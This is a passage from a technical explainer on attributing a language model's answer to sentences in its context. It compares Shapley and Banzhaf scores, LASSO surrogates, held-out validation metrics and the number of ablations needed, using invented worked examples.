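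In long contexts, the kernel weights masks very differently from coin flips. In the Antarctica example, which has 98 sentences, a little over a third of the kernel's finite weight is on masks that keep or remove at most three sentences. Only about 8% is on masks that keep between 39 and 59 sentences, the range that contains almost all coin-flip masks.

### Other keep probabilities and fixed-size masks

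Coin flips are only one way to draw masks. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, worked out what least squares estimates when each source stays with some other probability p. The weight of source i is still an average marginal effect, but now over sets S that contain each other source with probability p. They call it a weighted Banzhaf value. A product of k sources with coefficient a contributes a × p^(k−1) to each of them, so in the example source 1 has the value 2 + 6p², and sources 2 and 3 each have 6p²:

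| Keep probability p | Source 1 | Sources 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.86 | 4.86 |
| near 1 | 8 | 6 |

Near p = 0, the value is the effect of adding a source to an empty context, and near p = 1 it is the leave-one-out score. The Shapley value is the average over all p from 0 to 1, which Marichal and Mathonet describe as a centre of mass of the family. Averaging 6p² over that range gives 2, so the Shapley values are 4, 2 and 2.

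The choice of p can change which source ranks first. Suppose the 2 logits came from a source that had no part in the joint effect, so that g = 2v₁ + 6v₂v₃v₄. Source 1 has the value 2 for every p, and each of the others has 6p². At p = 0.5 the others have 1.5 each, so source 1 ranks first, but at p = 0.9 they have 4.86 each and it ranks last. All four Shapley values are 2.

Raising p gives scores that better describe small edits to the full context but are harder to estimate. Among 32 masks with p = 0.9, a given source is missing from only about three. The same LASSO penalty also removes larger weights, because its threshold, α/(p(1 − p)), rises from 0.04 logits at p = 0.5 to 0.11 at p = 0.9.

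Another option is to keep the same number of sources in every mask. Ilyas and colleagues did this with training data, training each network on a fixed fraction of the examples. Adding a source to a mask then means dropping another, so the scores measure the effect of swapping a source in rather than simply adding it. If every mask keeps two of the three sources in g = 2v₁ + 6v₁v₂v₃, the response score is 2 when source 1 is present and 0 when it is missing. The mean score with source 2 minus the mean without it is 1 − 2 = −1, although adding source 2 alone never lowers the score. The difference is negative because keeping source 2 sometimes means dropping source 1.

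Ordinary least squares has no unique solution here, because adding the same number to every weight and lowering b to compensate leaves all the predictions unchanged. LASSO chooses the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute weights. When most sources are irrelevant, this puts their weights at or near zero. If there are also many sources, the remaining weights are close to those for independent masks with the same average size. In the three-source example, LASSO would give weights of 2, 0 and 0 before shrinkage. These weights don't include the joint effect of 6 logits, because no mask keeps all three sources.

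### Does coin-flip weighting beat Kernel SHAP?

In the test where Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the top-scoring sources, ContextCite's uniform weighting did better than the Shapley kernel. Both fits used LASSO, and the Kernel SHAP scores came from the standard *shap* package. ContextCite's advantage was consistent across different numbers of ablations, and especially clear when there were few.

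Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for this result than Banzhaf values being a better target than Shapley values for context attribution. A gap caused by the choice of target should remain however many ablations are run, whereas a gap caused by noise should shrink as ablations accumulate, and ContextCite's advantage was largest where noise is greatest. Unequal weights generally make a regression noisier, because a few heavily weighted masks can dominate the fit.

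In theory, the test doesn't clearly favour either target. It removes a few sources from the full context, so for a single removal the ideal score is leave-one-out, which neither method estimates. Exact Shapley values could sometimes do better than exact Banzhaf values. In g = v₁ + 6v₂v₃v₄v₅, the Banzhaf value is 1 for source 1 and 0.75 for each of the others, while the Shapley values are 1 and 1.5. Removing source 1, which has the highest Banzhaf value, lowers g by 1 logit, while removing any of the others, which tie for the highest Shapley value, lowers it by 6. For other functions, exact Banzhaf values do better.

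Kernel SHAP is also not the most accurate way to estimate Shapley values. Witter and colleagues report errors up to 6.5 times lower with their own method across eight datasets. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) also found that Kernel SHAP gave poor accuracy for the number of evaluations it used. They worked with sets of eight Amazon reviews, for which exact Shapley values need only 255 summaries, though they scored the usefulness of newly written summaries instead of the probability of a fixed response. ContextCite's result is a good reason to prefer uniform weighting with 32 ablations, but it is little evidence of which exact values would be more useful. A fairer test of that would be to compute both sets exactly for short contexts, where a dozen sources need 4,096 runs.

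### Which value suits which question

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. For context attribution, the choice depends largely on how someone plans to use the scores.

Shapley values make most sense when there is a fixed amount to share out. Ye and Yoganarasimhan want platforms to pay the writers whose documents go into a generated summary, so the payments have to add up to the summary's value. They reject leave-one-out because two documents with the same useful content would both score zero, and neither writer would get paid. Shapley values divide the payment equally between the two. (So would Banzhaf values in this case, but they do not add up to the total in general.)

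The main weakness of Shapley values for payment is that they depend on how the text is divided. In the three-source example, joining sources 2 and 3 into one document changes the score to 2v₁ + 6v₁v₂, and the joined document has a Shapley value of 3. Split in two, the same text earns 2 + 2 = 4, so its writer would gain by splitting it. When two sources merge, their Banzhaf values add, so the joined document gets 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Witter and colleagues mention this property, called 2-efficiency, as a possible reason to prefer Banzhaf values when players interact. It is an advantage when scoring sentences or paragraphs, where the division is somewhat arbitrary. However, the property applies only to the merged sources, and source 1's Banzhaf value still rises from 3.5 to 5.

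Banzhaf values are best for predicting what happens under random removals, because the regression identity implies that no other linear surrogate has a lower average squared error over uniformly random masks. This makes them well suited to ranking many heavily shortened versions of a context, but less suitable for small edits. In the example, the Banzhaf surrogate predicts a drop of 1.5 logits when source 2 is deleted from the full context, while the true drop is 6.

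An editor who wants to know whether an answer would stay the same without one paragraph needs that paragraph's leave-one-out score rather than an average over random ablations. Instead of running the model once for every paragraph, the editor can use a fitted surrogate to pick a few candidates, then rerun the model leaving out one candidate at a time. This can miss a source that matters only when nearly all the others are present, because coin-flip masks rarely keep that many sources.

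## Testing a surrogate on ablations it has not seen

LASSO returns weights for any table of masks and scores, whether or not a sum of weights describes the model well. One can test this by using the surrogate to predict scores for ablations left out of the fit, then comparing the predictions with the model's actual scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users of their method to hold out a few ablations for this test before deciding whether to trust the weights.

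### Setting masks aside

The test has four steps:

1. Draw the masks, run the model on each one and record the response scores.
2. Pick some of the masks at random and put them aside before fitting anything.
3. Fit the surrogate to the remaining masks, the training masks.
4. Predict the response score for each held-out mask and compare it with the recorded score.

If step 3 involves choosing a penalty, that choice should use only the training masks. The usual method is five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training masks into five groups, fits the surrogate to four of them with a candidate penalty, and measures the error on the fifth, repeating until each group has been held out once. The penalty with the lowest average error is then used to fit the surrogate to all the training masks. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tune a LASSO this way, along with the boosted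 trees they use to find interactions. No tuning is needed when α is fixed at 0.01, as in ContextCite.

Someone who tries ten penalties and keeps the one that does best on the held-out masks will overestimate how well the surrogate predicts, because that penalty did best partly by luck on those masks. The same happens if they split the text in several ways and report only the split that does best.

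A context of six sentences has only 64 possible masks, so a random test mask can easily repeat a training mask. The test set should exclude any repeats. With 40 sentences, a repeat is practically impossible.

If model runs are expensive, cross-validation can supply the test as well. With 32 ablations in total and a fixed penalty, one can fit the surrogate five times, leaving out a different fifth each time, and take the prediction for each mask from the one fit that didn't include it. This gives 32 test predictions at no extra cost in model runs. (They slightly understate the accuracy of a final fit to all 32, since each comes from a surrogate that saw only about 26.)

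### Four measures

Let j run over the m held-out masks, with measured scores g(vⱼ), predicted scores ĝ(vⱼ), and ḡ for the mean of the measured scores.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) answers the question of how far off a typical prediction is, in logits:

RMSE = √( (1/m) × Σⱼ ( g(vⱼ) − ĝ(vⱼ) )² )

R², which studies in this area call faithfulness, compares the surrogate with a constant guess at the mean:

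R² = 1 − Σⱼ ( g(vⱼ) − ĝ(vⱼ) )² / Σⱼ ( g(vⱼ) − ḡ )²

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the mean has an R² of 0. A surrogate that does worse than that has a negative R², which has no lower limit.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) asks whether the surrogate puts the ablations in the right order. For each held-out mask, one adds up the scores of the sources it keeps, and then computes the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities. If there are no ties,

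LDS = 1 − 6 × Σⱼ Dⱼ² / ( m(m² − 1) )

where Dⱼ is the difference between mask j's rank by measured probability and its rank by summed score. Using logits instead of probabilities gives the same answer, because the logit rises whenever the probability does.

The top-k log-probability drop asks whether the highest-scoring sources are ones the response really depended on:

top-k drop = log f(all sources) − log f(all except the k highest-scoring)

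It needs no held-out masks, only one new run for each value of k.

### A test with eight masks

Take the library context again, now with all six sentences free to vary. Suppose that a fit to 32 training masks gives

ĝ(v) = −5.0 + 0.4v₁ + 2.7v₃ + 2.5v₄ + 0.1v₅

with zero weight for sentences 2 and 6. Here are eight held-out masks, again with invented scores:

| Sentences kept | Measured score | Predicted score | Measured minus predicted |
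|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −2.7 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 3, 5, 6 | −2.9 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| 1, 4, 5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2, 4 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | −3.9 | −4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2, 6 | −4.0 | −5.0 | 1.0 |

The squared errors add up to 4.46, so the RMSE is √(4.46/8), or 0.75 logits. The measured scores average −2.2, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 28.88. R² is therefore 1 − 4.46/28.88, or 0.85. Only the fourth and fifth masks are out of order, each by one place, so Σ Dⱼ² is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/504, or 0.976.

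The top-k drop uses the probabilities from the first section. Removing sentence 3, the highest-scoring source, lowers the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.05, a drop of log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77. Removing sentences 3 and 4 lowers it to 0.02, a drop of 3.69.

All of these results look good, but the errors in the last column follow the same pattern as in the fit by hand. Their sign depends on how many of sentences 3 and 4 a mask keeps, which wouldn't happen if they were random noise. No single number would have revealed the interaction, so it helps to look at the individual errors or to plot predicted against measured scores, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do for randomly chosen examples from three datasets.

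### What each measure misses

LDS is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the surrogate's predictions, not their size. If we double every weight in the library surrogate and leave the constant unchanged, the rank correlation is still 0.976, but R² falls to −2.54. A high LDS therefore doesn't justify reading a weight of 2.7 as an effect of 2.7 logits.

LDS can also be low for a surrogate that is nearly perfect. Suppose only one source matters, and the surrogate gives it the right weight and all the others zero. The surrogate then predicts only two distinct scores, which split the held-out masks into two groups. The measured scores still differ slightly within each group, and their ranks don't reflect how small these differences are compared with the gap between the groups. With many masks, the rank correlation is about 0.87, even if R² is 0.99.

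R² takes size into account, but in a small test it can depend on one or two masks. The two library masks that keep both sentences 3 and 4 contribute 71% of the variation in the measured scores. On the other six masks alone, R² is −1.58, though the rank correlation is still 0.94. About one in ten random sets of eight masks contains no mask that keeps both sentences.

Both R² and RMSE depend on the scale of the response score. If we convert the measured and predicted scores in the table to probabilities, R² rises to 0.94, because the errors among the six low scores nearly vanish. An RMSE of 0.75 logits is also hard to interpret unless we know how much the scores vary, and here their standard deviation is 1.90.

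The top-k drop depends only on which sources the surrogate ranks highest. A surrogate that gave sentence 3 a weight of 40 and sentence 4 a weight of 0.2 would get the same 2.77 and 3.69 as the one above, provided no other sentence scored higher than 0.2. A surrogate can therefore do well on this measure by finding the strong sources, even if its weights are badly wrong. The measure also has no natural zero. Sarpong and Commey describe a general objection to removal tests, which is that deleting parts of an input can produce something unlike what the model normally sees, and the output may change for that reason alone. A simple control is to measure the drop from removing k random sources of similar length.

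A complementary test keeps only the top k sources. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers call this test sufficiency and the removal test comprehensiveness. In the library example, it would keep only sentences 3 and 4. If the probability of the answer stayed near 0.80, those two sentences would be enough to support it.

Studies also define the removal measure differently. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) test *SPEX*, a method that adds interaction terms to the surrogate, by removing the r sources that the surrogate predicts will change the output most. They then divide the absolute change in the response score by the absolute score for the full input. This makes different inputs easier to compare, but the ratio can become very large when the full score is close to zero, as a logit is when the probability is close to 0.5. A fall of 5.28 logits is 3.8 times the library's full score of 1.39,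 but it would be about 66 times the full score if the answer had started at a probability of 0.52.

### Masks that keep most of the context

An R² of 0.85 on coin-flip masks shows only that a surrogate predicts well when about half the context's sentences are missing. Most users want to know about the full context. The library surrogate does worse there because its weights for sentences 3 and 4 are well below their leave-one-out scores.

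RMSE compares predicted and actual values, whereas a user asking about a removal cares about the change from the full context. Sarpong and Commey discuss infidelity, the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual changes from the original input. The library surrogate predicts 0.7 for the full context instead of 1.39, and this error affects every predicted change. For the eight masks above, the square root of the infidelity is 1.05 logits, compared with an RMSE of 0.75.

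The gap can be far larger. Suppose six sources have the response score

g = 4v₁ + 6v₂v₃v₄v₅v₆

so that the last five matter only when all of them are present. A coin-flip mask keeps all five just once in 32 draws. The best linear surrogate for such masks gives source 1 a weight of 4 and each of the others 0.375, and its R² is 0.82. In the full context, though, removing any one of the others lowers the score by 6, sixteen times what the surrogate predicts. If we test the same surrogate on masks that keep each source with probability 0.9, R² drops to −0.40.

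It therefore makes sense to test the surrogate on two sets of masks. The first comes from the distribution used in the fit, and shows whether the surrogate predicts well on the kind of masks it was fitted to. The second stays near the full context, and shows whether the weights predict the effects of small edits. This second set can be small: the full context, a few single removals of high-scoring sources, and a few single removals of sources with a weight of zero. Only the zero-weight removals can reveal sources like the last five in the example when the fit has missed them. Anyone who needs accurate values for every single removal, which is the target Liaw and colleagues set for their method, should estimate those values directly.

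### How many held-out masks a single response needs

If the predictions were unrelated to the measured scores, the rank correlation would still scatter around zero, with a standard error of 1/√(m − 1) for m held-out masks. With 32 masks the standard error is 0.18, so about one in twenty such surrogates would get an LDS above 0.35 or below −0.35.

For one response, an LDS of 0.3 from 32 masks is weak evidence that the weights predict the effects of ablations better than chance. Higher values are stronger evidence but still imprecise. By a standard approximation, an observed LDS of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85, so 32 masks are too few to show that a surrogate scoring 0.7 is better than one scoring 0.6. With eight masks the standard error is 0.38, so the library surrogate's LDS of 0.976 rules out chance but shows little more. Halving the standard error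 takes about four times as many masks.

Noise is less of a problem for benchmarks because it averages out across responses. Over 1,000 responses with 32 masks each, a standard error of 0.18 per response shrinks to about 0.006 for the mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average the LDS over many responses, though they don't say how many test masks they used. This average can rank attribution methods reliably, but a user may still not know how accurate the attributions are for a particular answer.

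The studies of interactions test each input much more thoroughly. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 random test masks per input, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. Testing this many masks is practical because the models are small. The largest language model in either set of tests has 8 billion parameters, and the movie-review tests use a compact classifier that does not generate text. For a large model with a long context, using more than 32 held-out masks may be impractical.

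Cohen-Wang and colleagues report high LDS values for linear surrogates on all their datasets, including Hotpot QA. On Hotpot QA, Kang and colleagues find that linear surrogates fitted with equal weight on all masks have an average R² of only 0.38 to 0.53, depending on the number of sentences. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used a smaller Llama model and replaced ablated text with a placeholder token instead of deleting it. The findings also needn't conflict, since R² counts errors in the size of the predictions that LDS ignores.

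### Why Shapley scores can have a negative R²

Butler and colleagues leave Shapley values out of their comparison, saying that Kang and colleagues had found them much less faithful than LASSO, with an R² below zero. The original results are more mixed. Kang and colleagues divided their inputs into 17 groups by dataset and length, and the average R² of the Shapley scores was negative in 11 of them. For movie reviews, with words as sources, it fell from 0.62 in the shortest group to −17.31 in the longest. For Hotpot QA, it was −1.09, 0.23, 0.13 and −0.31, from the shortest contexts to the longest. The equal-weight linear fits had an R² between 0.29 and 0.84 in all 17 groups.

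Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Shapley values are designed to add up to a total rather than to predict the output under random masks. Even exact Shapley values can fail the test, as the three-source example from the previous section shows. The response score was g = 2v₁ + 6v₁v₂v₃ and the Shapley values were 4, 2 and 2, so the Shapley surrogate is 4v₁ + 2v₂ + 2v₃, with a constant of zero to match the empty context. Its mean squared error over all eight masks is 7.5, which is larger than the response score's variance of 6.44, so its R² is −0.17. The Banzhaf surrogate has an R² of 0.65.

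Nearly all of that difference comes from the constant. The Shapley surrogate's predictions average 4, while the response score averages 1.75. If we lower the constant by 2.25 and keep the weights the same, R² rises from −0.17 to 0.62, almost as high as for the Banzhaf values. The Shapley weights are fairly good at predicting differences between half-empty contexts, but the requirement to match the empty and full contexts exactly makes all the predictions in between too high.

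This may also be why the movie-review results get worse with length. In a long review, almost every coin-flip mask keeps close to half the words, so the response score varies little from its average at that level of ablation. The Shapley surrogate predicts roughly the midpoint between the empty and full scores for such masks. If the actual average differs from that midpoint, R² falls by the square of the gap divided by the small variance of the scores. The results for LIME fit this explanation. LIME also gives more weight to masks near the full input, but its constant is unconstrained, and its R² was within 0.02 of the equal-weight fit in 16 of the 17 groups. Kernel SHAP's sampling error must also account for some of the loss, but the published averages don't show how much.

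Changing the test masks can reverse the ranking of the surrogates. In the three-source example, the Shapley surrogate is exact on the empty and full contexts, while the Banzhaf surrogate is off by 1.5 and 3 logits. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods make the same basic choices, including the distribution of perturbations. A negative R² on uniform masks is a good reason not to use Shapley scores to predict half-empty contexts, but it has little bearing on whether the scores divide credit fairly.

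### When the response score barely varies

R² divides the surrogate's squared error by the variance of the measured scores, which is sometimes very small. If the scores on the held-out masks have a standard deviation of 0.02 logits and the surrogate's RMSE is 0.03, R² is −1.25. If another draw of masks had a standard deviation of 0.03, the same error would give an R² of 0. Neither figure matters, because an error of 0.03 logits changes a probability by less than one percentage point.

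The answer about Sir Robert Askin's party, whose highest sentence score was 0.039, is probably a case of this kind. The report should state that no source mattered measurably and give the spread of the scores, but it should not rank the sources, because a ranking would encourage readers to interpret differences that are too small to matter. It should also give the score for the empty context, since flat scores alone don't show whether the model knew the answer from training or the text repeated the information throughout.

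Flat scores can also distort average R². Each movie-review group contains 20 reviews, so one or two with nearly constant scores could account for much of an average like −17.31. One interaction method in the same comparison has an average of −710.85. Because R² has no lower limit, the median over responses and the share of responses above some threshold are safer summaries than the mean.

### What a report of scores should state

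Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions of any kind. For scores from random ablations of a context, a reader needs at least the following:

- the model, the exact statement it was scored on, and how the text was split and removed;
- the scale of the response score, with its value for the full context and for the empty one;
- the number of training masks, the probability of keeping a source, the penalty and how it was chosen;
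- the number of held-out masks, with the RMSE beside the standard deviation of the measured scores, R² and the rank correlation;
- predicted and measured falls for a few single removals from the full context.

For the library, the surrogate had an RMSE of 0.75 logits on eight held-out coin-flip masks, where the measured values had a standard deviation of 1.90. Its R² was 0.85 and its rank correlation was 0.98. It predicted a fall of 2.7 logits from removing sentence 3 from the full context and 2.5 from removing sentence 4, but the measured falls were 4.33 and 4.14.

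## How many ablations are needed

In the Antarctica example, 32 ablations were enough to separate two important sentences from 96 others. They would not have been enough to measure all 98 sentences accurately, and no number of ablations would make a linear surrogate match the library figures. The number needed depends on what the scores are for:

- Finding the few strongest sources takes a number of ablations that grows slowly with the length of the context.
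- Estimating every source's value takes at least as many ablations as there are sources, unless most of the values are known to be near zero.
- Predicting the response under any mask may require interaction terms as well, and those can take thousands.

### Finding the few strongest sources

Ordinary regression needs at least 100 ablations to fit 100 unknown weights. To explain why ContextCite can use fewer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Theorems 7.16 and 7.20 of Martin Wainwright's textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2019). When only s of the d sources matter and a coin flip decides whether each source is kept, LASSO needs on the order of s log d ablations. For s = 5, using natural logarithms, s log d is about 23 with 100 sources and about 35 with 1,000. The number of ablations needed is these figures multiplied by an unspecified constant.

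Counting the possible answers makes the logarithmic growth more plausible. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 sources out of 100, and about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 out of 1,000. If each ablation ruled out half of the remaining candidates, the longer context would need only about 17 more ablations.

A rough calculation shows where s comes from. Suppose that s sources are worth w logits each and the rest are worth nothing. We estimate each weight in the simplest way, as the average score with the source minus the average score without it. Chance correlations between mask columns, described earlier, then give each irrelevant source a false weight. Each important source contributes about w/√n to this false weight, with a random sign, so together they contribute about w√(s/n). The largest false weight among d irrelevant sources is about √(2 log d) times bigger than a typical one.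 It stays below w if

n > 2s log d

which is 46 ablations for 5 sources out of 100. LASSO fits the weights jointly and so removes much of this false credit, but the calculation shows that the constant can easily double the number.

Results of this kind rest on four assumptions:

- At most s sources have weights that matter, and the others are at or near zero.
- The mask columns are close to uncorrelated, which independent coin flips ensure.
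- Whatever the linear surrogate leaves out behaves like noise of limited size.
- The penalty is large enough to suppress that noise.

For context attribution, the last two assumptions are the doubtful ones.

### Interactions act as noise

The noise in the weights comes from interactions between sources, not from the language model. The best linear surrogate's errors act like random noise in a regression on randomly drawn masks. Averaging them out requires drawing new masks rather than rerunning the same ones.

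For two sources with an interaction of c logits, the misses have a standard deviation of c/4. In the library example, the interaction between sentences 3 and 4 is about 3.1 logits, which gives 0.78. Now suppose that the library text had 100 sentences, nearly all of them irrelevant. With 32 ablations, each weight would have a standard error of about 2 × 0.78/√32 = 0.28 logits, and the largest false weight among the irrelevant sentences would be about 0.8. Sentences 3 and 4, with weights of 2.7 and 2.5, would still stand out clearly. A sentence with a true weight of 0.4 would be lost among the false ones, and lifting it above them would take about 140 ablations. (These figures assume that the fit handles the two strong sentences well, so they are on the optimistic side.)

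The penalty α should also grow with the noise. To set the irrelevant weights to zero with 100 sources and 32 ablations, α has to be at least about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. For noise of 0.78 logits that means about 0.2, which is twenty times ContextCite's fixed value of 0.01. A penalty of 0.01 suits noise of only about 0.04 logits. So when interactions are strong, ContextCite's list of non-zero weights will probably include many irrelevant sources, even if the top of the list is right. Choosing α by cross-validation would help, although 32 ablations provide little data for it.

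### What the experiments support

The theory doesn't specify the constant, so the case for 32 ablations depends on experiments. The earlier count of sources that matter covered 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles that average 103 sentences. Few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two, which supports the assumption that s is small. The count excludes effects just under that threshold, such as a 40% drop in probability.

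LASSO outperforms ordinary least squares on the same data by about as much as theory predicts. For a context of 103 sentences, ordinary least squares has no unique solution with fewer than 104 ablations. Its typical error on new masks should be about 2.3 times that of the best linear surrogate with 128 ablations, and about 1.3 times with 256.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw further gains with up to 256 ablations. This is to be expected, because an eightfold increase from 32 should cut the standard errors by a factor of about 2.8 if sampling noise dominates. They also ran 256 ablations for each response when they used the scores to check and improve a model's answers, which suggests that they saw 32 as a starting point.

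When each source is a single word, d, s and the noise are all likely to be larger. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that word-level scores may need more ablations.

### Estimating every source's value

Someone dividing a payment among 100 documents can't assume that 95 of them are worth nothing. Without this sparsity assumption, the number of ablations has to grow at least in proportion to the number of sources, d. Even a perfectly additive response score has d unknown weights, and each ablation gives only one equation for finding them.

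Liu and colleagues prove that a little more than this is enough for Banzhaf values. Their method, Kernel Banzhaf, fits ordinary least squares to uniformly random masks, relying on the identity between regression weights and Banzhaf values. To come within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible squared error, with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of ablations on the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(δε)

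The error in the values themselves is then at most

(sum of squared errors in the values) ≤ εγ × (sum of squared true values)

where γ is the variation that the linear surrogate leaves unexplained, divided by the variation it explains. For an additive function γ should be zero.

Liu and colleagues define γ using a regression with no constant term, so an average response far from zero also counts as unexplained variation. In the three-sentence library example, γ is 1.42 by their definition but 0.18 if the regression includes a constant. They report a median γ of about 100 on the datasets small enough to compute it, and call this typically small. But with γ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows the squared error to be ten times the size of the values.

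The measured errors were far smaller than that. On BRCA, a dataset with 100 features, 2,000 evaluations gave a median relative squared error of 0.0005, or about 2% of the size of the values. The usual alternative averages a random sample of marginal effects for each feature. Each effect takes two evaluations, so 2,000 evaluations provide only ten effects per feature, and the error was about 11%. Comparing the average score with and without each feature, using all the evaluations, gave an error of about 23%. Liu and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order on all eight datasets they tried, but these were tables of numerical features, and the results may not hold for sentences in a language model's context.

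The regression-adjusted estimators of Witter and colleagues also need a number of runs proportional to d. They use a surrogate's errors to correct the surrogate's own values. Sampling error affects only the correction, so it shrinks as the surrogate gets closer to g. The surrogate may be a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions that a linear fit treats as noise. With 40 evaluations per feature, the average squared error for Shapley values was about a quarter as large with trees as with linear surrogates.

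For 100 sources, though, 40 evaluations per source add up to 4,000 model runs. With few evaluations, trees do worse than Kernel SHAP because they have too little training data. Correcting a tree surrogate on the samples that trained it also typically made the error 1.8 times larger than correcting it on separate samples, while the choice of samples made little difference for linear surrogates. A linear surrogate is therefore the better choice with a few hundred ablations.

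### Pairing each mask with its opposite

The easiest way to reduce the number of ablations needed is to draw random masks in pairs, where the second mask keeps exactly the sources the first removes. Kernel Banzhaf uses this pairing, which lowered the error in Liu and colleagues' experiments but doesn't improve their theoretical bound.

A short calculation shows why it helps. Write xᵢ for +½ if a mask keeps source i and −½ if it doesn't, so that the opposite mask reverses every sign. A response score with nothing beyond pairwise interactions has the form

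g = c + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where aᵢ is the Banzhaf value of source i. Reversing all the signs leaves c and every product xᵢxⱼ unchanged. Subtracting the score of the opposite mask therefore cancels both, leaving 2Σ aᵢxᵢ, an exact equation in the Banzhaf values alone. Any d pairs whose equations are independent give all the values exactly, however strong the pairwise interactions are. The cancelled constant may also explain why Kernel Banzhaf did so much better than its guarantee.

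Three pairs from the library example show this at work:

| Sentences kept | Opposite mask keeps | Difference in score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | none | 5.29 | w₃ + w₄ + w₅ = 5.29 |
| 3, 4 | 5 | 5.16 | w₃ + w₄ − w₅ = 5.16 |
| 3, 5 | 4 | 0.22 | w₃ − w₄ + w₅ = 0.22 |

The solution is 2.69, 2.535 and 0.065, and the true Banzhaf values are 2.725, 2.5 and 0.03. The strong interaction between sentences 3 and 4 doesn't affect the result. Each value is off by 0.035 because of the small three-way term.

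Three-way interactions don't cancel, because reversing three signs reverses their product. Pairing gives more precise weights than independent masks whenever the unexplained variation comes more from even-sized products of the xᵢ than from odd-sized ones. This can hold even when three sources act together. For g = 2v₁ + 6v₁v₂v₃, pairing 32 masks lowers each weight's standard error from 0.53 to about 0.38 logits. Independent masks would need twice as many ablations to match that. ContextCite draws its masks independently, so it should be able to get this improvement without extra model runs.

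Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove a similar result for Shapley values. If no interaction involves more than two sources, Kernel SHAP with paired masks is exact once it has enough independent equations, and Permutation SHAP needs only one random order. Permutation SHAP adds the sources one at a time in that order, then again in reverse, and averages each source's two contributions. If two sources interact, each is added second in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the interaction. For 100 sources this takes 200 runs, since both orders share the empty and full contexts. Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal when interactions are only pairwise, so the 200 runs give both.

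### Every single removal from a few derivatives

Liaw and colleagues show that leave-one-out scores don't always need one run per source if one can take derivatives of the model. They replace the choice between keeping and removing a source with a variable that runs from 0 (kept) to 1 (removed). Increasing it gradually reduces the model's attention to the source's tokens. The response score becomes a smooth function of these variables, and they use its derivatives at the full context to estimate the score when any one source is removed.

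One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every dial. The score usually doesn't change in a straight line, so the slopes alone aren't enough, but there are too many higher derivatives to compute separately. Liaw and colleagues instead turn all the dials together in a random direction and measure how the slopes change along it. Each measurement, which they call a sketch, gives a noisy estimate of the curvature terms for every source. They average over several sketches, discarding the most extreme values, and then remove the sources with the least certain estimates one by one.

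With a constant chance of failure, the number of calls is on the order of

min( d, √(log(1/ε)) / ε )

The second term doesn't contain d, so in principle the number of ablations needed stops growing with the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to this kind of query can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires stability, which means that higher-order effects must fade quickly. Specifically, for every B, the derivatives of order r must have a combined size of at most α(B)/Bʳ, where size is the square root of the sum of their squares after dividing by r!. The error for each source is then at most ε × α(4), so the guarantee is weak if α(4) is large.

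That can be a serious limitation. Suppose five sources add 6 logits only when all of them are present, and partly ablating them scales this effect by the product of the fractions that remain. For this function, α(4) is about 700, so with ε = 1/16 the guarantee allows an error of about 44 logits for an effect of 6.

The constants are also large. With ε = 1/16 and a 10% chance of failure, the settings in the proof require about 12,800 evaluations. If the context has fewer sources than that, the algorithm removes each source in turn. Proofs often use loose constants, so the method may do much better in practice. A sketch also takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass, because it needs higher derivatives and complex numbers, and it requires access to the model's internals.

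So far, the only practical test has used one prompt. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, 12 short passages and a question that only one of them answered. They directly measured the effect of removing that passage and used eight sketches per trial for the other eleven. The derivatives shrank over the four orders they examined, which fits the stability condition, but only after they set aside the passage that mattered most. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing each of the 12 passages directly might have been faster.

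### Choosing the next mask from earlier results

Random masks keep testing sources that already look irrelevant. The 2025 paper *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* tries to avoid this with a method called CAMAB. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates, and each pull used to learn about a poor machine is one not used on a good machine. CAMAB treats the sources as the machines, and the reward for a subset of sources is how well it supports the original answer.

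CAMAB chooses subsets by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each source's relevance, draws one random value from each distribution, and runs the model on the sources with the highest draws. It then updates the distributions and repeats. A source that looks useful usually gets high draws. A source with little evidence either way has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets a high draw and is tested again. A source that has repeatedly failed to help is rarely selected again.

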